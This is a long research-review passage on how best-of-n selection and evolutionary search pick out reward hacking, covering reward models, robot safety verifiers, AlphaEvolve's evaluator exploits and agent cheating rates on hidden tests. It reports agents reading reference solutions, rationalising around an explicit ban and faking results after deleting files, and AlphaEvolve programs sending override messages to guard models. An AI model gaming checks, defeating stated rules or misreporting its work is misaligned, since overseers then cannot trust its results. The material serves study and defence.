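A reward model converts each answer into a list of internal numbers before it produces a score. Yu, Wu and Block trained a second, smaller network to predict those numbers, using answers that the language model had written to GSM8K's training problems. The network's predictions are worse on unfamiliar answers. The method subtracts a multiple of each answer's prediction error from its reward-model score and keeps the answer with the highest result. Nobody has to label the answers as right or wrong.

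They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, drawing n = 1 to 512 answers per question and checking the selected answers against the correct ones. They used the two harder question sets, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, to test whether a network trained only on GSM8K answers would still help on other kinds of questions. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

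| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu, Wu and Block's figures still show accuracy there falling 1.5 points from its peak, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with n. On the two harder sets, accuracy was highest when answers were chosen by familiarity alone, without the reward model, so the penalty helped there mainly by counteracting a poor reward model.

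Some of the gain may also come from the penalty filtering out badly formatted answers. The prompt required the final answer in a fixed format, and Yu, Wu and Block note that on easy problems most answers contained the right number but some did not follow the format. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

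The penalty hardly helped when the second network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal numbers. Larger second networks predicted the reward model's numbers more accurately but did slightly worse at selection, apparently because they predicted them well even for unusual answers.

The method helps enforce restrictions only to the extent that violations look unusual. A program that searches the file system for the answer file might receive a large penalty, while a tidy program that lists the answers in an ordinary table might not. The method also penalizes answers that are unusual because they are excellent, so a Go program with a similar rule would have been less likely to play AlphaGo's Move 37.

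### Accuracy can hide a broken restriction

These experiments show that selection can lower true quality even without retraining. They provide much less evidence about restrictions, because they count answers that are wrong or that a judge rates poorly, and a wrong answer in GSM8K doesn't break any rule.

Rare violations are also harder to detect in such experiments. Wrong answers are common, so their effect can show up within a few hundred draws. If one in 10,000 draws is a copier and copiers always win, they make up only 4% of the winners at 400 draws. A researcher who stopped there could easily miss them in the average.

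A violation may even raise the score on the independent measure, as when a program finds the answer key and copies the right answers from it. Hidden tests expose a program that copied only the answers to the visible tests, but not one that also obtained the hidden answers. To study restrictions, researchers need a record of how the system produced each answer as well as whether the answer was right.

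### Forecasting a behavior before it appears

Designers need to estimate the rate of a dangerous behavior before it first occurs. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are possible because researchers can calculate the probability that a language model will write a particular sentence, even when that probability is tiny. They can therefore learn how likely a query is to produce a harmful answer even if it has never produced one in testing.

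Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they calculated the probability that a model would respond with a specific sentence of harmful instructions. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. They then tried to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries using the results from only 100 to 1,000 others.

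Jones and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose this probability is 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the trend continues, the probability is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. Testers who collected one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would probably see no harmful answers. But if a system drew 100 answers to the worst query in 100,000, there would be an 81% chance that at least one was harmful. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

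The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72% of the time. Errors this large matter when a designer chooses n. With a forecast base rate of one in 10,000, the chance of a violation among 100 draws is about 1%, but it rises to 39% if the true rate is 50 times higher.

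A model can give the same harmful instructions in many different words, so the probability of any one wording understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key term. The forecasts remained useful. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such answers more than half the time. But a few hundred draws will usually miss a very rare behavior, so this approach loses the main advantage of calculated probabilities. Forecasts for programs that defeat restrictions would have the same problem.

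Jones and colleagues also forecast choices that more closely resemble breaking a restriction. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option had the model seek power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and varied the instructions describing the model's job, such as assisting with sales or medicine. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the bad option on any question were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 when no set of instructions in the test had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does with real tools.

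All of these forecasts extrapolate from few queries to many and assume that the kinds of queries are the same in testing and in use, so they don't cover users who adapt their queries to get past the model's safeguards. Developers can instead search directly for prompts that cause a failure, but Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by covering the wrong prompts.

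## Experiments with robots that must respect safety limits

The experiments with language models graded final answers, so they rarely revealed whether a system broke a rule before reaching its answer. A robot simulator can record both whether the robot finished its task and whether it touched something it had to avoid.

Developers already use best-of-n sampling to make robots more reliable. The policy is often a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) used a learned verifier to choose among sampled actions, and success on unfamiliar real-world tasks rose from 35% to 60%. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) chose among five short action sequences at a time and raised success on real robots by an average of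 35%. In simulation, their gains leveled off beyond eight candidates. These success rates don't measure whether the robots stayed within safety limits.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured safety directly in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They kept the policy fixed and varied the number of candidates and the accuracy of the verifier.

### How the experiment worked

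The tasks come from a benchmark for simulated robot arms introduced in *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each task has a goal, such as putting an apple on a plate, and safety constraints, such as staying clear of an obstacle, which the simulator checks at every time step. Khattar and colleagues used four groups of tasks: grasping objects at safe points, working with people, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding a human hand that holds an object. Each group has five instructions at three levels of difficulty, which makes 60 cases in total. They ran every case ten times for each verifier and each number of candidates.

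The policy was a version of the model π0.5 fine-tuned for this benchmark, whose training demonstrations contain no collisions. At each decision it proposed between 1 and 75 short action sequences. The verifier simulated five steps of each sequence and scored the result. The robot carried out five steps of the best-scoring one, then repeated the process. An episode could last 200 steps, or 40 rounds of selection.

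Half of the score was for safety and half for progress on the task. In the paper's formula, a predicted violation in one of the five steps lowers the score by 0.1 points, and grasping the target object raises it by 0.2. The safety restriction was therefore mainly a penalty in the score, which enough progress could outweigh.

Khattar and colleagues used three copies of the physics simulator as verifiers, each with a deliberate error. One added random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The errors affected only the predictions, because the robot acted in the unaltered simulator. The researchers also used the unaltered simulator to rescore the selected actions and to serve as an accurate verifier for comparison.

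### Results over all 60 cases

Safe completion means the robot finished the task without any violations. The last column gives the share of episodes with at least one violation.

| Verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
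| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Three flawed verifiers together | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, drawing more candidates did not make the robot more dangerous, even with a flawed verifier. But the flawed verifiers achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion and only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. The drop in violations, from 10.3% to 9.1%, is small enough to be due to chance.

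### Cases where more candidates did harm

Averages can hide tasks on which a larger batch made things worse. Khattar and colleagues give several examples, which they chose after seeing the results:

| Tasks | Verifier error | Candidates | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with people, hardest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Avoiding table clutter, easiest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
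| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Handing over a soda can | Noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

Each figure for the two groups of tasks comes from 50 episodes, so the fall from 82% to 70% is a difference of six episodes. Each figure for a single task comes from only ten. With 12 groups of tasks, three kinds of error and six batch sizes to compare, some reversals would appear by chance. When Khattar and colleagues used 18 repetitions per case, safe completion still fell for working with people, from 77% to 64%, but the result for table clutter became weaker.

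It is also unclear how many of these cases are reward hacking. The clearest sign would be a predicted score that rises while the accurate score of the same actions falls. In the two groups where the arm was too strong, the predicted score fell when the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. The pattern did appear when the robot had to place a frying pan and the verifier used noisy positions. From 5 to 75 candidates, the predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196 while the accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished this task with the noisy verifier, but always did with the accurate one. It broke no safety constraint with either verifier.

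### Unsafe actions that looked safe

Selection can produce a violation in two ways. In the first, the verifier predicts the violation, but the action makes so much progress that it still scores highest after the penalty. This can happen even with an accurate verifier, and a designer can prevent it by raising the penalty or filtering out every action with a predicted violation. In the second, the verifier wrongly predicts that the action is safe, which Khattar and colleagues call a missed unsafe choice.

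To isolate the missed violations, they tested a filter that admits only actions predicted to be safe and picks the one with the most progress. They applied it to saved decisions from the noisy-position runs in the 40 cases at the two easier levels. Each decision had 75 saved candidates, so they could give the filter the first 5, the first 10 and so on, with everything else unchanged. The filter chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with all 75. Judging by the roughly 20,000 decisions recorded across all 60 cases, even 161 is only about 1% of decisions.

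Part of the increase may come from decisions where no candidate in the smaller batch passed the filter. This happened 268 times with 5 candidates and never with 75. Khattar and colleagues left these decisions out of the counts, so the larger batches had 268 more chances to produce an unsafe choice, probably in some of the more dangerous situations. These extra decisions could account for all 66 additional unsafe choices.

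Even then, the result could be harmful. Suppose every available action is unsafe and the filter wrongly admits 5% of them. With 5 candidates, at least one gets through 23% of the time. Otherwise, the robot has no approved action and could stop. With 75 candidates, at least one gets through 98% of the time, so the filter would rarely stop the robot.

The noisy verifier makes a new random error for each candidate, so a batch has many chances to include an unsafe action that looks safe. But missed unsafe choices also became more common when the verifier was consistently wrong about the arm. As the batch grew, they rose from 17 to 50 when it modeled the arm as too weak and from 16 to 42 when it modeled the arm as too strong. These counts come from the ordinary weighted score, but the filter would have picked the same actions. Total violations did not rise, so larger batches probably removed some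 violations that the verifier could predict and added others that it missed.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 robot verifiers, argues that good average accuracy is enough for a verifier that ranks candidates generated without regard to its score. It sets a stricter standard for verifiers used in training or to block actions as the robot runs, which is that no search can find inputs with badly wrong scores. The policy in Khattar and colleagues' experiment did not target the verifier's errors, but missed violations still increased with the number of candidates. Good average accuracy may therefore not be enough for ranking large batches either.

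Engineers who design systems by optimization have measured a similar weakness. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, studied learned models that predict whether a design, such as a water network, meets a requirement. They added a safety margin large enough to cover the model's error on about 90% of random designs, but in the worst case it covered the error on only 17% of the designs the optimizer chose. The optimizer looks for the cheapest design that the model accepts, which often lies at the limit, where a small error is enough to break the requirement. They instead set the margin using a sample of the optimizer's choices, checked against an accurate simulator. Every margin approved this way kept violations below its target on new problems.

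Imperfect safety filters can still be useful. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a learned filter prevented most of a simulated planner's collisions without reducing the number of goals the planner reached. However, the filter's statistical guarantee covers random actions and does not yet extend to those a planner proposes.

### Softer selection and reweighted scores

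Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies with 75 candidates. One was soft best-of-n, which favors high scores without always taking the highest. They tested four strengths of selection on all 60 cases, and a different strength worked well for each type of error:

| Verifier error | Best-of-75: safe completion, violations | Soft selection: safe completion, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% |
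| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% |

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the same cases were used to compare the strengths and to measure the gains. A designer would also need to know which error the verifier has before choosing the strength.

With the arm errors, soft selection using a flawed verifier produced more safe completions than the 49.8% from ordinary best-of-75 using the accurate one. The difference may be due to chance. But even the accurate verifier checks only five steps ahead, so its score is a proxy for finishing the whole task safely, and always choosing the top-scoring candidate may rely on that score too heavily.

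The other remedy was to change how much safety and progress count. For each type of error, Khattar and colleagues fitted the two weights to saved decisions so that the selected actions would score well in the accurate simulator. They then tested soft selection with the original weights and with the new ones. On the hardest tasks that involve people, when the arm was too strong, safe completions were 34 out of 50 with the original weights and 43 with the new ones, and episodes with violations fell from 6 to 2.

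On the 57 cases not used for fitting, the new weights helped slightly when the arm was too strong but did harm when it was too weak, lowering safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raising violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. The fit for each arm error used only 90 decisions from three cases, which may not represent the rest. The new weights also changed how sharply the system favored high scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the balance between safety and progress.

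With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, apparently because the noise made the safety predictions so uninformative that ignoring them gave the best average score. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. A designer who automatically tunes a score for average performance can therefore accidentally remove a restriction from it.

All of these results come from one policy in simulation, with errors the researchers built into the verifier. A five-step prediction also misses violations that happen later, such as a collision at the end of a long reach. Because the policy had no information about the verifier and wasn't trained against it, the experiment shows how selection can pick out accidental mistakes, but not how often a policy that had learned to exploit the verifier would succeed.

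### Scores learned from people and images

Other robotics studies from 2026 use learned scores, whose errors nobody designed. They measure success at the task instead of safety.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained scorers on people's judgments about which of two robot movements was better. Their planner starts with a policy that imitates demonstrations, draws 256 noisy variations of the policy's plan, and executes an average weighted toward the variations with high scores. In a simulated task, the policy alone opened a drawer in all ten runs. When the planner strongly favored high scores from a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons, it failed in all 20 runs, and its true return was 76% lower than the policy's. In one recorded run, the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it.

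The usual check did not reveal the problem, because this scorer agreed with 97% of the held-out human judgments. But people had been unable to choose between the movements in 55 of the 300 pairs, and the planner had to rank similar options like these. Another scorer, trained on 500 artificial comparisons, ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns.

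Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-n with noisy copies of the policy's action. With a verifier trained on 500 comparisons, the action chosen from 16 candidates was already worse than a single noisy action. With 2,000 comparisons, the chosen action was better than a single noisy action at every batch size they tried.

The source of the training data also matters. When half of the 500 comparisons showed the planner's own movements, the return under strong selection rose from 504 to 834. Another method used 100 ranked pairs of the planner's proposals to decide how far to trust the scorer. With rankings based on true returns, it kept 86% to 94% of the policy's return on two tasks where strong selection did badly. When the rankings came from the same person who had labeled the scorer's training data, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. Rankings from that person can't reveal mistakes that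 the person and the scorer share.

A planner can also exploit errors in its own predictions. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planners that use a learned world model. One planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. In a navigation task, its plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted outcomes kept improving. Each round samples from a distribution fitted to the sequences kept in the last one, so increases in a bad plan's probability can compound, as they do when a policy learns from its own selected outputs.

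This decline varied across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. They reduced the problem by training a small network to infer the robot's actions from the predicted results. The planner then penalized plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones, which raised success on the navigation task after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%.

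Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied robots that act on the wrong object, which comes closer to breaking an instruction. They trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a visual critic that scores camera images of each attempt. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised success by 13.9 points and hardly changed the wrong-drawer failures. On a real robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with the critic, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

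Khattar and colleagues attribute this effect to a critic that scores some failures above real successes. Luo and colleagues found that the effect can occur without this ranking. In the main experiment, wrong-drawer attempts scored 0.61 on average and successes scored 0.64. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most were failures that made little progress. Mild optimization makes any outcome more common if it scores above the attempts it can replace. With stronger optimization, the outcomes with the highest scores predominate. In some runs those were wrong-drawer attempts, so the success rate fell.

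A developer can check for this before training by scoring a few hundred of the original policy's attempts and comparing the average score for each kind of failure with that of the attempts it competes with. The check was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, including seven where the result was predicted in advance. But someone must first label the failures, so the check misses any kind that nobody has thought to look for or that the original policy has not yet produced.

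## Observations of program search and of agents given many attempts

In the main robot experiment, researchers deliberately built errors into the verifier, and the policy had no chance to adapt to them. In working systems, the errors are unintended, and later candidates often build on earlier candidates that exploited those errors.

### How AlphaEvolve differs from best-of-n

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary program search, starts each round from some of the best programs of earlier rounds. According to Georgiev and colleagues, a run needs thousands of samples from the language model, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system of the same kind, used millions.

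The n-fold limit on best-of-n applies to draws from one policy with one prompt. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain earlier winners, so the limit holds within a round but not across rounds. Suppose an exploit needs two changes to a program, and the model makes each change in one rewrite out of 200. A single rewrite makes both changes one time in 40,000, so the best of 1,000 rewrites of the original program contains the full exploit at most 2.5% of the time. If the 1,000 rewrites are split into two rounds of 500, and the first change alone gives the program the top score, the second round can start from a program that has it, and the chance rises to 84%. If the first change doesn't raise the score by itself, the search will probably drop it, and the advantage of using two rounds disappears.

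Candidates are also harder to count. For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues asked the language model for a program that searches for a mathematical object, rather than for the object itself. They gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the best object it found. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of scored objects. A designer who counts only the calls will greatly underestimate how thoroughly the system has searched for gaps in the evaluator. An ordinary optimization program can also find such a gap even if the language model never proposed exploiting it.

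### A score better than the best possible

Georgiev and colleagues describe one such gap in detail. The problem is to find the fewest triangles a large network can have, given its share of all possible links. A network with half of the possible links can have almost no triangles, but one with two-thirds of the links must contain at least 22.2% of the possible triangles.

Researchers asked AlphaEvolve for 100 networks and plotted each as a point, with its share of links on one axis and its share of triangles on the other. They joined the points with straight lines and used the area under the lines as the score, with smaller areas scoring better. AlphaEvolve soon achieved an area smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible for a valid answer.

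The evaluator measured real networks only at the 100 points and joined them with straight lines. But the true curve arches upward between certain points, so a straight line between two of them passes below it. At 60% of the links, for example, the line between the two networks above gives 13.3% of the triangles, while the true minimum is 14.2%. The search had placed its points where the straight lines cut off as much of the curve as possible.

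Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score by using two facts about the true curve. It never falls as the share of links grows, and it never rises more than three times as fast as that share. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and they counted only the area beneath all the lines. With the same two networks, the new method gives 22.2% at 60% of the links, which is too high, but the method can never give a figure that is too low. The search could then improve its score only by supplying better networks, and it converged on the correct curve.

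The researchers could recognize the impossible score because another mathematician had already proved what the true curve is. On an open problem, the same score might have passed for a discovery. The language model could not have recognized the error, because they had asked it only for 100 lists of numbers, without naming the problem. They call such results a "cheating phenomenon", but in this case the term describes the outcome and does not imply intent.

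A result can be surprising because the researchers made a mistake rather than because the system found an exploit. On a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what Georgiev and colleagues believed to be the complete answer. They checked and found that they had overlooked a condition in the problem. After correcting the mistake, they proposed two inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

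### Exploits in other AlphaEvolve runs

Georgiev and colleagues' first problem was to find a function that maximizes a ratio of integrals. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. It always eventually proposed a very irregular function whose integrals the numerical method estimated wrongly, which produced an impossibly high score. They write that they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, a setup that improved the known bounds on similar problems. This change restricts what the search can propose without changing the scoring formula.

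In another experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program could pay to learn the function's value at a point, or pay more to question a cheap language model that had been given the function. The team had told this model to answer simple questions and never to reveal the whole function. Eventually, the programs phrased their questions so that the model sometimes included the formula in its reply, and the best programs were those that obtained it fastest. These programs were restriction-defeating proposals in the full sense, because they got round a rule the designers had stated.

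The rule had depended entirely on the second model's behavior. The team closed the leak by moving the rule into the environment, which passed on only "yes" or "no" and turned every other reply into "yes". The cheap model still got many answers wrong, so the final programs were less reliable than the team had hoped.

On one logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve made a series of small gains that led to breaking the rules. Its programs questioned three guards, each played by a cheap language model with instructions about when to lie, and then opened one of three doors. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood the complicated questions. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. Later programs sent the guards messages meant to override their instructions, and the average rose through $96, $98 and $103 to the maximum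 of $110. In its written reasoning, AlphaEvolve's language model had proposed attacking the simulation instead of playing by the puzzle's rules.

Each of these versions earned slightly more than the one before. A search that keeps high scorers can reach the final message through such small gains, even if the starting prompt would almost never produce it. Georgiev and colleagues report the winnings at each stage but not the number of programs tried, so nobody can calculate how much the rounds of selection contributed.

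### Preventing exploits in advance

The team also closed some loopholes before a search could exploit them. In a problem that required cylinders to all touch one another, two nearly parallel cylinders can appear to touch extremely far away, where rounding errors hide the gap between them. The evaluator therefore counted a contact only inside a box of limited size. In a problem about polygons, moving some corners very close together could have produced a good score, so the scoring formula divided by the square of the shortest side.

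A stricter evaluator usually takes longer to run. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions. For another, they estimated how large or small a polynomial gets on a circle by checking a limited number of points during the search, then rechecked the winning polynomials at more points.

Rechecking takes little work because it covers only the winners. But if the search has mostly exploited flaws in the fast evaluator, every winner may fail the recheck, leaving the designers with nothing to use.

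### Perfect scores and weak tests

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, used AlphaEvolve on an open problem about singularities, with no known answer to compare against. Singularities are the points where a geometric shape has a corner or crosses itself, and mathematicians remove them through a series of steps called blow-ups. To prove that the series ends, they look for a ranking function, which measures how bad a singularity is and must keep decreasing. Bérczi allowed the function's value to stall or rise for a limited number of steps.

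In the first few runs, the evolved functions used information that revealed how far the process had gone, such as the number of new surfaces the blow-ups had created. A function can decrease at every step by using such a number to count steps, without measuring the singularity. Bérczi then limited the functions to a fixed list of measurements and added a test that identical inputs always produce identical outputs.

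Bérczi also found that a perfect score could reflect an easy set of tests, and added harder singularities whenever a function passed too easily. One function made no errors on 71 test cases and suggested a general conjecture, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to the conjecture. After Bérczi expanded the set to 100 cases, including the counterexamples, a new function made no errors. The larger set rules out more bad functions, but it is still a finite sample chosen by someone who knew how the earlier functions had failed.

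Engineers can also judge the result of a search on data from outside the training set. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave AlphaEvolve an existing probe design to improve and scored new designs by a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks. They compared the new designs with others on test prompts absent from the training and validation data. These included very long prompts and known methods of getting past safeguards, both of which the other data lacked. One evolved probe outperformed the alternatives, with an estimated probability of more than 95% that the advantage was real.

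Probes trained from different random starting points varied widely, and simply choosing among many of them also improved results on both the validation and test data. Theory predicts this when a scorer's errors are small compared with the real differences between candidates.

The same probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defense. Held-out test prompts measure how a probe handles existing prompts, but an adaptive attacker keeps searching for one the probe misses. An evolutionary search similarly keeps looking for programs that its evaluator scores highly, including any that it scores highly by mistake.

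### Searching for the gaps on purpose

Some researchers now use language models to find an evaluator's weaknesses before a search does. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a procedure in which one model tries to pass a test without doing the task, and another changes the test to block that method. The attacking model can read the test's source code, and repairs go into a shared collection of defenses for use on other tasks.

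One of the tests was KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics chips. The repairs cut the success rate of a set of publicly reported exploits from 62% to zero, although the repair process had not used those exploits. Legitimate solutions passed as often as before. On Terminal Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39% across 77 tasks. Terminal Bench tasks vary far more than KernelBench's, which may make a repair for one task less useful for others.

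Defenses developed with a weaker attacking model also worked against stronger ones. Repairing KernelBench against attacks by Gemini 3 Flash cut the attack success rate of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 from 61% to zero. This is encouraging for designers who must protect an evaluator against future models, but a limited number of attacks could miss a rarer exploit.

### How often agents cheat

Agents that use a computer have many ways to pass a test dishonestly, and researchers have begun to count how often they do so. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, copied the reference solution and the hidden tests for each of 89 Terminal Bench tasks into a folder that the agent could open. A monitoring program recorded any access to those files, so they didn't need a person or another model to judge whether the agent had cheated. They ran five models once on each task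 under each of five sets of instructions:

| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The figures in the first column probably overstate rule-breaking. A note in the folder described the files as reference solutions and tests, but the text that Roth and colleagues reproduce contains no instruction to stay out. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The second column is closer to real use, since a designer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list exploits that nobody has found yet.

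In one run, GLM-5.2 got around an explicit ban on reading the files in a folder by running the scripts there. Its reasoning then included the argument that the instruction banned reading the files but not running them.

At rates this high, even a small batch is likely to contain a cheating run. If every task had the same rate of 11.8% per run, ten runs on one task would include at least one cheating run about 72% of the time. The number of runs matters more when cheating is rare. Three models never opened the folder after the explicit ban, in about 88 runs each, but this is still compatible with an average rate of up to 3.4%. At that rate, 100 runs would contain at least one violation 97% of the time.

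Newer models cheat less in some tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of results from 25 of its own scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

A model's cheating rate on one test may be a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues gave four of the models they studied two other cheating tests. In one, the task's tests contradicted its description, so an agent could pass only by writing special cases for them, and the models did so 78% to 100% of the time. In the other, they cheated at most 2% of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in the folder test and least often in the test with contradictory requirements.

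### One hundred runs at 0.8%

Suppose a company runs an agent 100 times on a task and keeps the best result. If the agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating on each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%.

That calculation assumes that every task has the same rate. If cheating is concentrated in a few tasks, a company that works on one task is less likely to see it. The table keeps the average at 0.8% over 25 equally likely tasks but changes how the cheating is distributed:

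| Tasks where the agent ever cheats | Cheating rate on those tasks | Chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs on a random task |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 0.8% | 55% |
| 5 of 25 | 4% | 20% |
| 1 of 25 | 20% | 4% |

In the second case, the company has an 80% chance of picking a task where the agent never cheats. If it picks one of the other five, a cheating run is almost certain. The average of 20% describes neither kind of task well. If the company instead spread its 100 runs evenly over all 25 tasks, the chance of seeing at least one cheat would be just over 55% in the second and third cases.

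In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three models to find shortcuts in 1,860 agent tasks without access to the grading code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). Some of the other tasks may have weaknesses that the models missed.

Best-of-n selects a cheating run only if no other run scores higher. *Tmax* (2026) reports two clear cases of cheating by a small agent trained on terminal tasks, and both runs scored zero. In one, the agent used a secret key taken from inside the program it was supposed to break. In the other, it accidentally deleted the original documents and then made up the results. Best-of-n would have discarded either run if another attempt at the same task had scored above zero, but it would not have restored the deleted documents.

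A cheating run is most likely to be selected on hard tasks. Roth and colleagues found that agents opened the folder more often on tasks that took longer to solve, and fewer honest runs are likely to pass those tasks. A company that wants to use many attempts on its hardest problems should therefore measure the cheating rate on those problems rather than on an average task.

### Agents that share discoveries

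The 100-run calculation also assumes that the agents don't communicate. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, September 2026) compared independent agents with teams that shared a folder and a log of their findings. Each team consisted of copies of the same model, with no leader or assigned roles.

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0% of games. The best of five independent agents solved 2.2%, and it took about 33 independent agents to match the team. Teams of five used nearly twice as many output tokens as five independent agents, so part of the gain came from extra computation. But independent agents needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the team to match its success rate.

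In one game, a single agent succeeded in 9.4% of trials. The n-fold limit for three agents is about 28%, but teams of three succeeded 90% of the time. In another game, all 64 single agents failed, while teams of five won 65% of the time. These results are possible because an agent that reads a teammate's findings no longer draws from the distribution measured in single agents.

Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage on long tasks. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a task of classifying points in a network, a single team of ten scored 79.0 on average, against 69.1 for the best of ten independent agents. But one team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

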